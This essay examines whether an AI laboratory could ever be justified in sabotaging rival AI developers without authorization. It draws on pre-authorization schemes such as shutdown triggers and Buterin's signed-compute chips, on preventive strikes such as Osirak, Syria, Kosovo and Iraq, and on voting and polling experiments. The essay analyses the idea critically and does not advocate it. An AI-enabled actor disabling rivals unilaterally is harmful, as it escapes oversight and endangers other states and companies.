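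In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, reported that an informant had described plans to exterminate Tutsi. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters promptly told him that this went beyond his mandate. In April 2008 US Treasury officials wrote a plan for rescuing the banks, but they didn't expect Congress to pass it before a crisis. The UN adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, but only four states had ratified it when al-Qaeda attacked in September 2001. The eventual decisions on the bank rescue and terrorist financing were fast partly because the plan and the treaty had already been written, and a disaster then removed the opposition.

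Four cases chosen for being unusually slow or fast can't show how long permission usually takes, and none of them involved permission to attack companies in another great power. Resolution 1373 passed because all five permanent Security Council members wanted it. The United States and China both have leading AI companies, and either could veto a resolution allowing the laboratory to sabotage its rivals. The Council is at least paying attention to AI. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it on AI's risks on 23 September 2026.

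The answer may also come quickly and be no. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of development that month, President Trump dismissed the idea within days, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 55% to 77% of American adults in five national polls said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but polls don't authorize anyone to act.

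### Permission granted in advance

Prior authorization is the main way people try to avoid choosing between waiting for permission and acting alone. They do the slow work of reaching agreement in advance, so that an emergency requires only a quick decision.

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets the president shut down the American data centres running an AI system, for at most 60 days, if two of three named inspectorates report that the system is copying itself onto outside computers. A court reviews the order within a month, and the law lapses after two years unless Congress renews it. This law has a trigger, a named decision-maker, limits, an expiry date and later review. Without a trigger, it would give the president a general power over data centres, and if it didn't name a decision-maker, officials would spend the emergency arguing about who was in charge.

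The American president's authority over nuclear weapons is the most extreme existing example. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, which might leave the president ten minutes to respond, so the president can order a launch without anybody else's consent. The arrangement names a decision-maker but has few of the other features. The president could also order a first strike. The authority lasts for the president's whole term. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but any formal review would come after the war. Since 2016 some members of Congress have tried unsuccessfully to require a declaration of war before a first strike.

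In the late 1950s President Eisenhower came closer to the full idea by authorizing certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies if they couldn't reach the president in time. That added a trigger, but he kept the arrangement secret, so neither Congress nor the public could judge whether the trigger was sensible.

Planning for asteroids has the opposite weakness, because the triggers are clear but nobody is in charge. In 2014, with the UN's backing, observatories and space agencies set up one group to issue warnings and another to plan missions. The first group warns governments when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The second starts studying possible missions if the object is more than 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years.

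The first trigger was tested in January 2025, when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%, 33 days after the asteroid's discovery. The estimate rose to about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero within a week as astronomers took more measurements. The rule called only for warnings and planning at 1%. If it had ordered a launch, it would have committed governments to a needless mission. A similar rule for AI might allow inspections on slight evidence but require much stronger evidence before anyone cut the power.

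However, neither asteroid group can order a launch. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, but states haven't agreed on who may decide to do so in an emergency. They could disagree sharply, because a push that was too weak might move the impact from one country to another. If the mission needed a nuclear explosive, states would also have to address the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and would probably take the question to the Security Council.

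In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed building the permission into the hardware. According to Windows Central, he wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that kept it running only if it received up to three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The same signatures could work for every machine, so the signers couldn't shut down China's machines and leave America's running.

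Under Buterin's design, the machines stop within a week if the signers are deadlocked, whereas a laboratory that asks a deadlocked Security Council for permission gets nothing while its rivals carry on. The length of a laboratory's lead therefore hardly matters under Buterin's design, because no one has to win a vote before that lead runs out.

The drawback is that the machines might stop by accident. Suppose the system needs all three signatures, and each body has a 1% chance each week of failing to sign because of a strike, a budget dispute or a cyberattack. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is then 1 − 0.99^156, or 79%. If any one signature is enough, accidental shutdowns almost never happen, but a deliberate shutdown requires all three bodies to refuse. Requiring two of the three signatures would be a compromise, with about a 1.5% chance of an accidental shutdown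 each year.

### How it could go wrong

Somebody has to certify that the trigger has occurred. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed them data from a training exercise. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alarm within minutes. They could do this because the exercise data hadn't affected the satellites and radars. An asteroid threat is even easier to confirm, since astronomers in many countries can observe the same object.

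Most of the evidence about a dangerous AI system is on its developer's computers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But Landemore and Tang (2026) object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. A rival company would have little reason to trust the results, and a rival government would have even less.

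The trigger is also hard to word. A precise one, such as "copies itself onto outside computers", misses dangers that nobody foresaw, and developers can train a system to stay just short of it. A vague one, such as "poses an unacceptable risk", covers everything but lets the decision-maker act at will. The asteroid groups avoid this problem because size and probability of impact capture most of what matters about an asteroid, but nobody has found two numbers that do the same for AI.

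Standing powers also tend to grow, and expiry dates seem to limit them better than careful wording does. In September 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for that month's attacks and anyone who had harboured them. It set no end date, and more than a decade later American presidents were relying on the same law to bomb Islamic State, a group that didn't exist under that name in 2001. The bank rescue law was also used to rescue car companies, but the Treasury's power to make new commitments under it expired in October 2010.

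Rivals may fear a standing power as much as a secret plan, especially if that power lets the American president sabotage foreign AI projects. They would have less to fear from an authority that also applied to American projects and depended on evidence they could check. Verification is central to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues because its parties would not trust one another. Buterin wants to avoid giving the power to any single company, and EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he rejected a plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead.

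The greatest difficulty may be getting states to agree before the danger is evident. States planned together for asteroids without much trouble, perhaps because no country knows where the next one will land and nobody profits from asteroids. With AI, the leading states know they are leading, and their companies would lose money in a pause. Buterin's plan would also take years, because hardware would have to be replaced. A state that kept its unmodified machines would gain most from everyone else's pause, so the others would want proof that no state had kept any.

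People can agree to build tools for slowing AI research before they agree on who may use them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories want industry, government and society to have the option of gaining time, but they don't say when anyone should use it. Leaving that open makes the request easier to support, and having the tools ready would shorten the delay if governments later decided to act. But states would still have to agree on when to use the tools and who decides, which are the questions they find hardest.

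### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, would give ordinary people part of the decision. Her September 2026 essay with Tang proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

The essay compares the AI race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can catch a hare alone, a poor but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. Similarly, companies and countries would be better off slowing down together, but each fears being the only one to do so. On this view, they need assurance more than force. Landemore thinks this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe.

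If the race is a stag hunt, this is a sensible remedy. It fits the part of Fudenberg and Koh's model in which firms hold back if they expect others to. It would not work on a government that preferred winning to a shared slowdown, and Trump's remark suggests that preference.

A full assembly would also be slow. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly began to discuss abortion in November 2016, and the country voted in a referendum 18 months later, in May 2018, though this was only one question in one country. In an earlier essay from August 2026, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore admitted that "we may not have that much time" and proposed to work at three speeds. AI chatbots would first consult as many people as possible and produce an interim statement within months. Online discussions between people would then correct the statement, and national assemblies, referendums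 and finally a global assembly could replace it over several years.

The first stage is fast enough. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. But all of them had chosen to use Anthropic's product, and an AI company both asked the questions and supplied the interviewer. Landemore concedes that such a statement would have limited legitimacy, and that AI models' values are often more extreme than the public's. So the form of permission that could arrive before a laboratory's rivals catch up is the one a suspicious government could most easily dismiss.

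An assembly could decide in advance how much risk people will accept and what officials may do when a trigger occurs, and could judge afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. It would be poorly suited to deciding in an emergency whether a particular system has escaped. Its slowness in setting the limits does no harm unless an emergency comes first. An assembly that began now and kept to Ireland's timetable would finish in the middle of 2028.

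## Past cases of protective action without a mandate

In five cases, a government, alliance or company acted to prevent what it claimed was a grave danger, without authorization that others thought necessary, and the aftermath is well documented. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and the United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003. On a far smaller scale, an American start-up released a sun-dimming gas over Mexico in 2022. People who favour acting without authorization can point to Syria and Kosovo, their critics can point to the invasion of Iraq, and both cite the 1981 raid. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Fields compares that raid with the recent American and Israeli raids on Iran, which might also qualify, but it is too early to know their long-term effects.

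### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Israel had already tried diplomacy, a press campaign, sabotage and assassination. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought Iraq might have several bombs within four years. He told the public that "later may be too late, perhaps forever", as CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012) recounts.

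Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council, including the United States, voted 15–0 to condemn it in *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*. President Reagan suspended a delivery of fighter jets to Israel, but the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* says his administration softened its position within about a week. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in September 1982, the Americans walked out and stayed away for months.

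The raid on Osirak also harmed the United States, which hadn't approved it. Many governments assumed that the United States was complicit. An American intelligence assessment from July 1981, quoted in the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, concluded that the attack had hurt American interests and might divide the United States from moderate Arab partners.

Iraq's reaction did more lasting harm. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to compare the weapons effort before and after the raid, and finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Until then Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been "both directionless and disorganized", with no staff or budget of its own, but three months later it had both. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, yet after a decade of gross inefficiency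 Iraq was still on the verge of a nuclear weapon.

The most quoted figures for this growth come from the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the programme went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade. But Reiter also links the growth directly to the raid. He writes that Saddam Hussein brought his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from prison that September and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel.

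People who think the raid succeeded point out that Iraq had no bomb when the United States went to war with it in 1991. In what Reiter considered the best available defence of the raid, Jeremy Tamsett argued that it forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and try to enrich uranium, which Iraq never mastered. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the uranium route was harder. The disagreement is over how much plutonium Iraq could have got from Osirak if Israel had not bombed it.

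Tamsett assumed that Osirak could produce 25 kilograms of plutonium a year. Most of the estimates that Reiter collected ran from one to eight kilograms, and even a very sophisticated bomb needs about five. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and hide the work from French technicians who were always there. Tamsett suggested that, without the raid, Iraq might have put its resources into a secret plutonium reactor instead. Reiter replied that Iraq's later plan for such a reactor never got beyond theoretical studies and relied on parts salvaged from Osirak.

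Bad management also delayed Iraq's bomb. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) describes scientists who promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, then blamed one another when it didn't come. She thinks Iraq would still most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait. On this evidence, Israel's raid removed a closely watched reactor that was poorly suited to making bombs, and a hidden programme that nearly made one took its place.

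A mandate would probably not have changed Saddam's response. He wanted to deter Israel, and he would have wanted to even if the Security Council had approved the bombing. The harm came mostly from the attack itself and the fact that Iraq's scientists survived it and could start again.

But seeking a mandate might have prevented a mistake. Begin's deputy prime minister and his chief of military intelligence were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb, but Begin overruled them. Other governments had information that supported the doubters. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear*, reports that in July 1980 a French official told American diplomats that France had secretly treated the uranium fuel to make it useless for weapons. American officials also found no evidence of a secret bunker that Israel said was under the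 reactor. This looks like the unilateralist's curse. But France was hiding the treatment from Iraq, so it might also have kept quiet in a public debate at the UN.

### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush preferred diplomacy. Israel then acted without the Security Council's permission or an American request.

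Almost no government besides North Korea's condemned Israel's attack on the Syrian site, and the Security Council did nothing. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA, complained that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could see it. Israel said nothing officially for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and built something else there.

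Israel had no more authorization to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 than to bomb Iraq's in 1981, so the missing mandate can't explain why the two reactions were so different. Iraq had declared Osirak and let inspectors in, so bombing it was also an attack on the inspection system. Syria had hidden its reactor from the IAEA and couldn't complain loudly without drawing attention to it. Israel's silence also made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. The laboratory planning a week of sabotage couldn't expect similar silence, because a company whose lawful data centre had stopped working would have good reason to complain.

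Syria is not known to have started building another reactor. The Arms Control Association concludes that force can end the nuclear ambitions of a country that lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer's October 2011 International Security policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A country at an early stage may decide that starting again is not worth it. One that is partway to making its own nuclear fuel might give up or become more determined. A country that has already mastered the process can rebuild fastest, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb.

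This hypothesis is based on very few attacks. Civil war broke out in Syria less than four years after the raid, so nobody can tell whether Assad would have tried to build another reactor. The best argument for the raid is that Islamic State captured the surrounding area during the war, in 2014, and could have seized a reactor there.

Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and headed Israeli military intelligence during the raid on Syria, has claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its nuclear programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this, and Braut-Hegghammer's findings from Iraq are strong evidence against his claim about Osirak. The leading AI companies are much more like her third kind of country than like Syria, because after an attack on their chips they would still have their engineers, published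 research and probably their backups.

### Kosovo and Iraq

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It didn't seek the Security Council's authorization because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Waiting was hard to defend after Rwanda, where the Council had acted too late. All 19 NATO governments agreed to the campaign. Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Council to demand a halt and lost by twelve votes to three.

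The NATO allies stayed together through 78 days of bombing, even though polls found that more than nine in ten Greeks opposed it. The UN also helped afterwards, despite the lack of a mandate. On 10 June the Security Council approved a peacekeeping force and a UN administration for Kosovo. Russia voted for the resolution and sent troops.

Russia had reacted angrily at first. It suspended cooperation with NATO, and its parliament postponed a vote on START II, a treaty to cut nuclear weapons, but ratified it a year later. Other effects lasted longer. In 2000 Russia adopted a military doctrine that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons first, and many analysts think Kosovo was part of the reason. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo as a precedent when he annexed Crimea in 2014. He might have annexed it anyway, but he could use the precedent to answer Western objections.

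Some of the harm from NATO's Kosovo campaign was not caused by the lack of a Security Council mandate. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three people and setting off large protests in China, and it could have made the same mistake with a mandate. Serbian forces also drove out many more Albanians once the bombing had started, and Serbia's leaders would probably not have shown more restraint if the Council had approved it.

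The United States and Britain had more of a claim to authorization when they invaded Iraq in March 2003. The UN Security Council had unanimously warned Iraq four months earlier of "serious consequences" if it didn't disarm. But most members didn't think the warning permitted an invasion, and the two governments gave up on a second resolution when they couldn't get the votes.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq attracted much less help than the 1991 war, which the UN Security Council had authorized. Allies paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost of the 1991 war, but the United States paid for most of the 2003 war itself. In 2003 Turkey's parliament fell three votes short of letting about 60,000 American troops invade from Turkish territory. That July India refused to send soldiers for the occupation, but said it could consider doing so if the UN gave an explicit mandate.

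India's refusal suggests that the mandate mattered, though governments also use the UN as an excuse for refusing unpopular requests. The Council authorized a multinational force in Iraq that October, but India, France and Germany still sent no troops. By then the occupation was going badly, and the mandate came too late to give them a say in whether to invade.

Surveys of foreign opinion help separate the effects because they show when people changed their minds. In surveys for the US State Department soon after the Kosovo war, about three quarters of Germans and three fifths of the French viewed the United States favourably. The Pew Research Center found roughly three fifths in both countries in 2002. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, it found 25% in Germany and 31% in France. Both figures rose above 40% by June, then fell below 40% the next year.

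The steepest fall in opinion came before the search for weapons in Iraq had failed and before the occupation had gone wrong, so neither can explain it. But people may have opposed the war itself, or disliked Bush, whatever the Security Council decided. Survey experiments that vary only the Council's approval isolate its effect better. Kosovo also shows that a war without a mandate needn't damage opinion much. The danger there was visible on television every night, and most Western European governments had helped decide how to respond.

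The false claims about weapons did separate and lasting damage. In August 2013 the British government asked parliament to support military action after a chemical attack in Syria. Parliament refused, and Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. American intelligence agencies had also become more careful. In 2007 they told Bush they were confident Syria had a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, and Bush gave this as a reason for not bombing it. A developer that attacked its rivals over a danger that turned out not to exist would make the next warning about AI harder to believe, even if that warning was true.

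Other governments had to consider whether the United States might invade them after Iraq. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, and American intelligence later judged that Iran had stopped designing a weapon that autumn. But North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two months before the invasion and tested a bomb in 2006. If fear of the United States influenced all three, expecting an attack can lead some governments to give up their weapons programmes and others to speed them up. It is hard to know how much that fear mattered. Libya, for example, had been negotiating for years, and its programme had never worked.

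Authorization doesn't necessarily stop other governments from fearing attack. In 2011 the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and the air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry declared that Libya had been tricked into disarming. From its point of view, the mandate had not made the attack any less threatening, and may have shown that the UN would not protect even governments that had disarmed.

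### Balloons over Mexico

In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from the Mexican state of Baja California. In the upper atmosphere the gas forms droplets that reflect sunlight, so a large enough release would cool the planet. The company didn't ask Mexico's permission. It didn't track or recover the balloons, so it didn't know what happened to the gas.

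The launches became widely known that December. On 13 January 2023, the Mexican environment ministry announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments (Government of Mexico, *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico*, 2023). The government gave few specifics (Changemakr, *Mexico plans to ban solar geoengineering after rogue experiment*), but the announcement was enough to stop the company's work in Mexico. *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (de la Garza, 2023) reported that the work was on hold until the company could collaborate with officials. The company soon resumed launches in Nevada.

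Of the five cases, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a missing mandate. The company planned to put between 10 and 500 grams of gas in each of its next balloons, while power stations and volcanoes release millions of tonnes a year. Nobody was hurt, and the climate didn't change. Mexico reacted to the lack of consent and to what larger releases might do. But the company had also annoyed people by selling "cooling credits" for an untested method, and critics might have objected less to a careful university team.

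Harvard researchers did seek permission for a small experiment called SCoPEx, which they spent years preparing with advice from an independent committee. In 2021 they called off a test flight in Sweden that would not have released any particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a single flight, whereas the company that didn't ask permission made two releases and then faced a ban.

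This supports the view that seeking permission can mean never acting. It doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, because a few more years without the experiment did no obvious damage. Unauthorized launches may also make permission harder for everyone else to get. Mexico's announcement covered future researchers who might have asked, as well as the company that hadn't. The company learned nothing about cooling the planet from its balloon flights, but it gave its opponents an argument for a ban. On his website (2023), the political scientist Frank Biermann, who opposes solar geoengineering, welcomed the new policy and attributed it to the flights.

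### Why some reactions were stronger

| Case | Who had agreed | Reaction elsewhere | What the target could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel's cabinet | Condemned unanimously but punished lightly | Start a larger programme in secret |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 19 NATO governments | Russia broke off cooperation, then resumed some of it | Drive out more civilians, but not stop the bombing |
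| Iraq, 2003 | The US Congress and some allied governments | Allies refused help and foreign opinion collapsed | Fight an insurgency |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel's cabinet | Almost none | Very little |
| Make Sunsets, 2022 | The company | Some critics called for limits on the whole field | Forbid further launches |

Wider agreement didn't reliably bring a milder reaction. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 without anyone else's consent and met almost no backlash, while the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with political support from dozens of governments and met a great deal. The strength of the reaction more closely matches the target's ability to respond. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq could rebuild because it had scientists and oil money. Syria had relied on North Korea for its reactor and couldn't easily replace it. Mexico could stop a company's solar geoengineering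 balloons by announcing a ban, because the company needed somewhere to launch them.

Secrecy before the act made surprise possible, but it also kept out people who might have corrected the actor's mistakes. Secrecy afterwards reduced the backlash only in Syria, where the target also wanted secrecy. Success did not guarantee a favorable first reaction. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid although the bombs had clearly hit the reactor, and American officials did not widely praise the raid until after the 1991 war, when it seemed to have kept Iraq from getting a nuclear bomb. An AI developer that hoped success would win people over might have to survive years of hostility first.

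It also matters whether others can limit or undo the action. NATO stopped bombing once Serbian forces agreed to leave Kosovo, and then let the UN run the province. The United States overthrew Iraq's government and dissolved its army, and the UN Security Council couldn't reverse either when it later gave its approval. But an act isn't necessarily acceptable because it is reversible. Mexico announced a ban after Make Sunsets' releases, even though they were so small that there was nothing to undo.

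States that are frightened enough may not wait for a mandate. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, who struck when they thought the other country might use a bomb or become more aggressive. A rule that depends on governments fearing condemnation may therefore fail when people most want it to work, including when states racing to build AI use sabotage to deter each other.

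Five cases can't establish which of these factors matters most, especially since several of the factors vary together. The cases are also famous, and people remember an intervention more easily than a decision to wait. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but didn't. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the nuclear war that advocates of an attack had feared never happened. A fair comparison would include many more decisions to wait, along with any successful sabotage that has stayed secret.

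No actor in these cases could disarm everyone at once, which is a larger difference from the AI case. Israel removed one reactor, and NATO fought one government while Russia kept all its nuclear weapons. The nearest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some Americans urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own, but President Truman rejected the idea. The United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning quickly, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. An AI developer able to disable every rival would have less to fear from retaliation than Truman did, provided the attack worked everywhere. If it missed a few laboratories, their owners would already know how to rebuild and would have the same reason as Saddam to do so in secret.

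## Experiments, surveys and simulation games

Experimenters can invent a situation and change one detail at a time, which lets them separate influences that are mixed together in past cases. But both sides of this dispute worry about what frightened people would do, and a student playing a game for $25 or a voter reading about an imaginary war has little reason to panic.

### Rules that people voted for

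People who vote for a rule often obey it. Voting may have made them more willing, or they may be people who would have obeyed it anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman separated these explanations in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) by letting a computer overrule some of the votes.

In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, in changing pairs. Two players who both cooperated earned 50 points each, worth a dollar, and two who both defected earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. By the tenth round, only 7% of the students were cooperating.

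Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's score from 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating earned 2 points more than defecting if the other player cooperated, but 30 fewer if the other player defected. Cooperating made sense only for a player at least about 94% sure the other would cooperate, so it depended on trust, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. Nearly half the students voted against the fine.

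The computer ignored some groups' votes and imposed or withheld the fine at random. Students knew whether their group's vote or the computer had decided. Among students who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round if the vote had imposed the fine, but only 58% if the computer had. Among students who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%.

Players also learn from a successful vote that others in their group want to cooperate, but this explains little of the difference. In extra sessions, the researchers told some players that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine that the computer was imposing. Cooperation among those who had voted for the fine was then 62.5%, still far below 82%. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the effect to this information.

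The students who voted against the fine are the best guide to how states might treat a mandate they opposed. At first they cooperated no more than if there had been no vote. But over all ten remaining rounds, they cooperated 44% of the time when the fine was chosen by vote and 26% when it was imposed, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. States that opposed an AI treaty might also start to cooperate after seeing its members comply, but a laboratory with a six-month lead may not have time to wait for them.

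The evidence is weaker for whole groups than for individuals. In groups with tied votes, where chance alone decided whether the fine came from the vote or the computer, average cooperation was 52% under a chosen fine and 44% under an imposed one. There were only 11 such groups, so the difference could easily be luck. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirmed the 2010 result with a new method but found no such effect in an experiment where each person's pay depended only on their own work. Voting may therefore matter mainly when people need assurance that others will cooperate, as they would in a joint slowdown.

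A neutral computer imposed the fine in these experiments. A laboratory that sabotaged its rivals would stand to gain, so it might cause more resentment. Dal Bó and colleagues were also unsure whether their results applied to states.

### The Security Council's approval

Political scientists have studied permission to use force more directly. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter examined all the military disputes involving the United States from 1945 to 2001. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, they found that presidents who obtained the Security Council's authorization to use force had approval ratings up to nine points higher than presidents who didn't. A difference that large could turn minority approval into majority approval, but most people's opinions would stay the same.

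The Council may have approved the operations that Americans would have liked anyway. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose which respondents read that the UN has approved. The blog post's author ran one about a president's proposal to send ground troops abroad, and found that UN endorsement mattered even to Republicans. Other researchers, including Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, have found that Americans support military action more when the Security Council has endorsed it. In a separate study in Brazil and China, UN approval had a larger effect on support for using force than whether the target was a democracy.

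Approval might work as a sign that the action is wise. Few voters can judge a military plan, but they can see that governments with different interests have examined it and agreed. Or people may think that states ought to get permission, which would make approval a reason for support in itself. If approval is only a sign, a laboratory could offer other evidence instead, such as a favourable review by scientists from several countries, but that wouldn't be enough if people care about permission itself.

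Researchers have tested these explanations in online experiments that told respondents about vetoes. If people use the Council as a source of advice, they should learn little from the veto of a country that objects to everything, but treat an ally's veto as a warning. An ally's veto did reduce support. Respondents who read about it changed their minds about whether the operation was legitimate, legal and in America's interest, but they didn't expect it to cost more, last longer or kill more soldiers. People therefore seem to treat approval partly as advice, but also to care about permission itself.

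On either explanation, the American president's approval would do little to win the laboratory support abroad. People in Beijing would expect the president to back an American company, so they would learn nothing from it, and they wouldn't think the president entitled to give permission on China's behalf. Approval from a government whose own companies stood to lose would be much more persuasive.

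International backing can also mean several things. *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020) used a hypothetical American plan for a safe zone in Syria to separate kinds of backing that usually occur together. A similar study of AI would need to distinguish governments that only approve of an intervention from those that take part in it.

Most of this research covers people in the country that would use force, but much of the backlash would come from other countries. Public opinion in those countries could still influence what their governments do. *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies* describes an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament responded to a crisis scenario, with the researchers varying whether the public favoured force. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and thought that defying the public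 would seriously damage them politically.

Officials may care about approval more than voters do. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey experiment in which American foreign policy elites responded more strongly to multilateral approval than a national sample did. This gives some support to the view that a mandate would reduce backlash, because elites would decide whether to retaliate. But these elites were also American, and Chinese officials might react differently to an attack on Chinese companies.

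### Who Americans think should decide about AI

Poll results on who should be in charge of AI depend heavily on the choices offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The reported answers included no scientific or international body.

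Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey from about ten weeks earlier that did offer such bodies as options. The firm asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, then national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies, first in the Fox poll, came fourth. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* adds that around half of adults favoured some kind of scientific organization. The institute is not neutral, but later polls by others also show a preference for independence. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reported that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry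 to regulate AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked only whether federal or state governments should lead, 52% chose the federal government.

Poll respondents favour independent experts, who can't give a laboratory permission to attack anyone. But governments could authorize an intervention in advance and have such experts certify that the trigger for it has been met.

Wording also affects how much caution people seem to want. Hendrix collected the questions from two national polls taken about a week apart in September 2026. Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one or the other. CBS News and YouGov asked about the speed of AI research and development without mentioning safety, and 55% chose to stop or slow down. The share wanting a complete stop was 30% in the first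 poll and 12% in the second. The samples also differed, but a campaigner trying to show the "strong public buy-in" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires could get a higher figure by mentioning safety in the question.

None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept a company or a single government using AI to stop everyone else. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but some of those voters might welcome an action that prevented anyone from building it. In a poll described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), voters from both parties said that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. If the question mentioned billionaires, it was a leading question. The same voters ranked AI last among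 13 issues, so their views may be easy to change.

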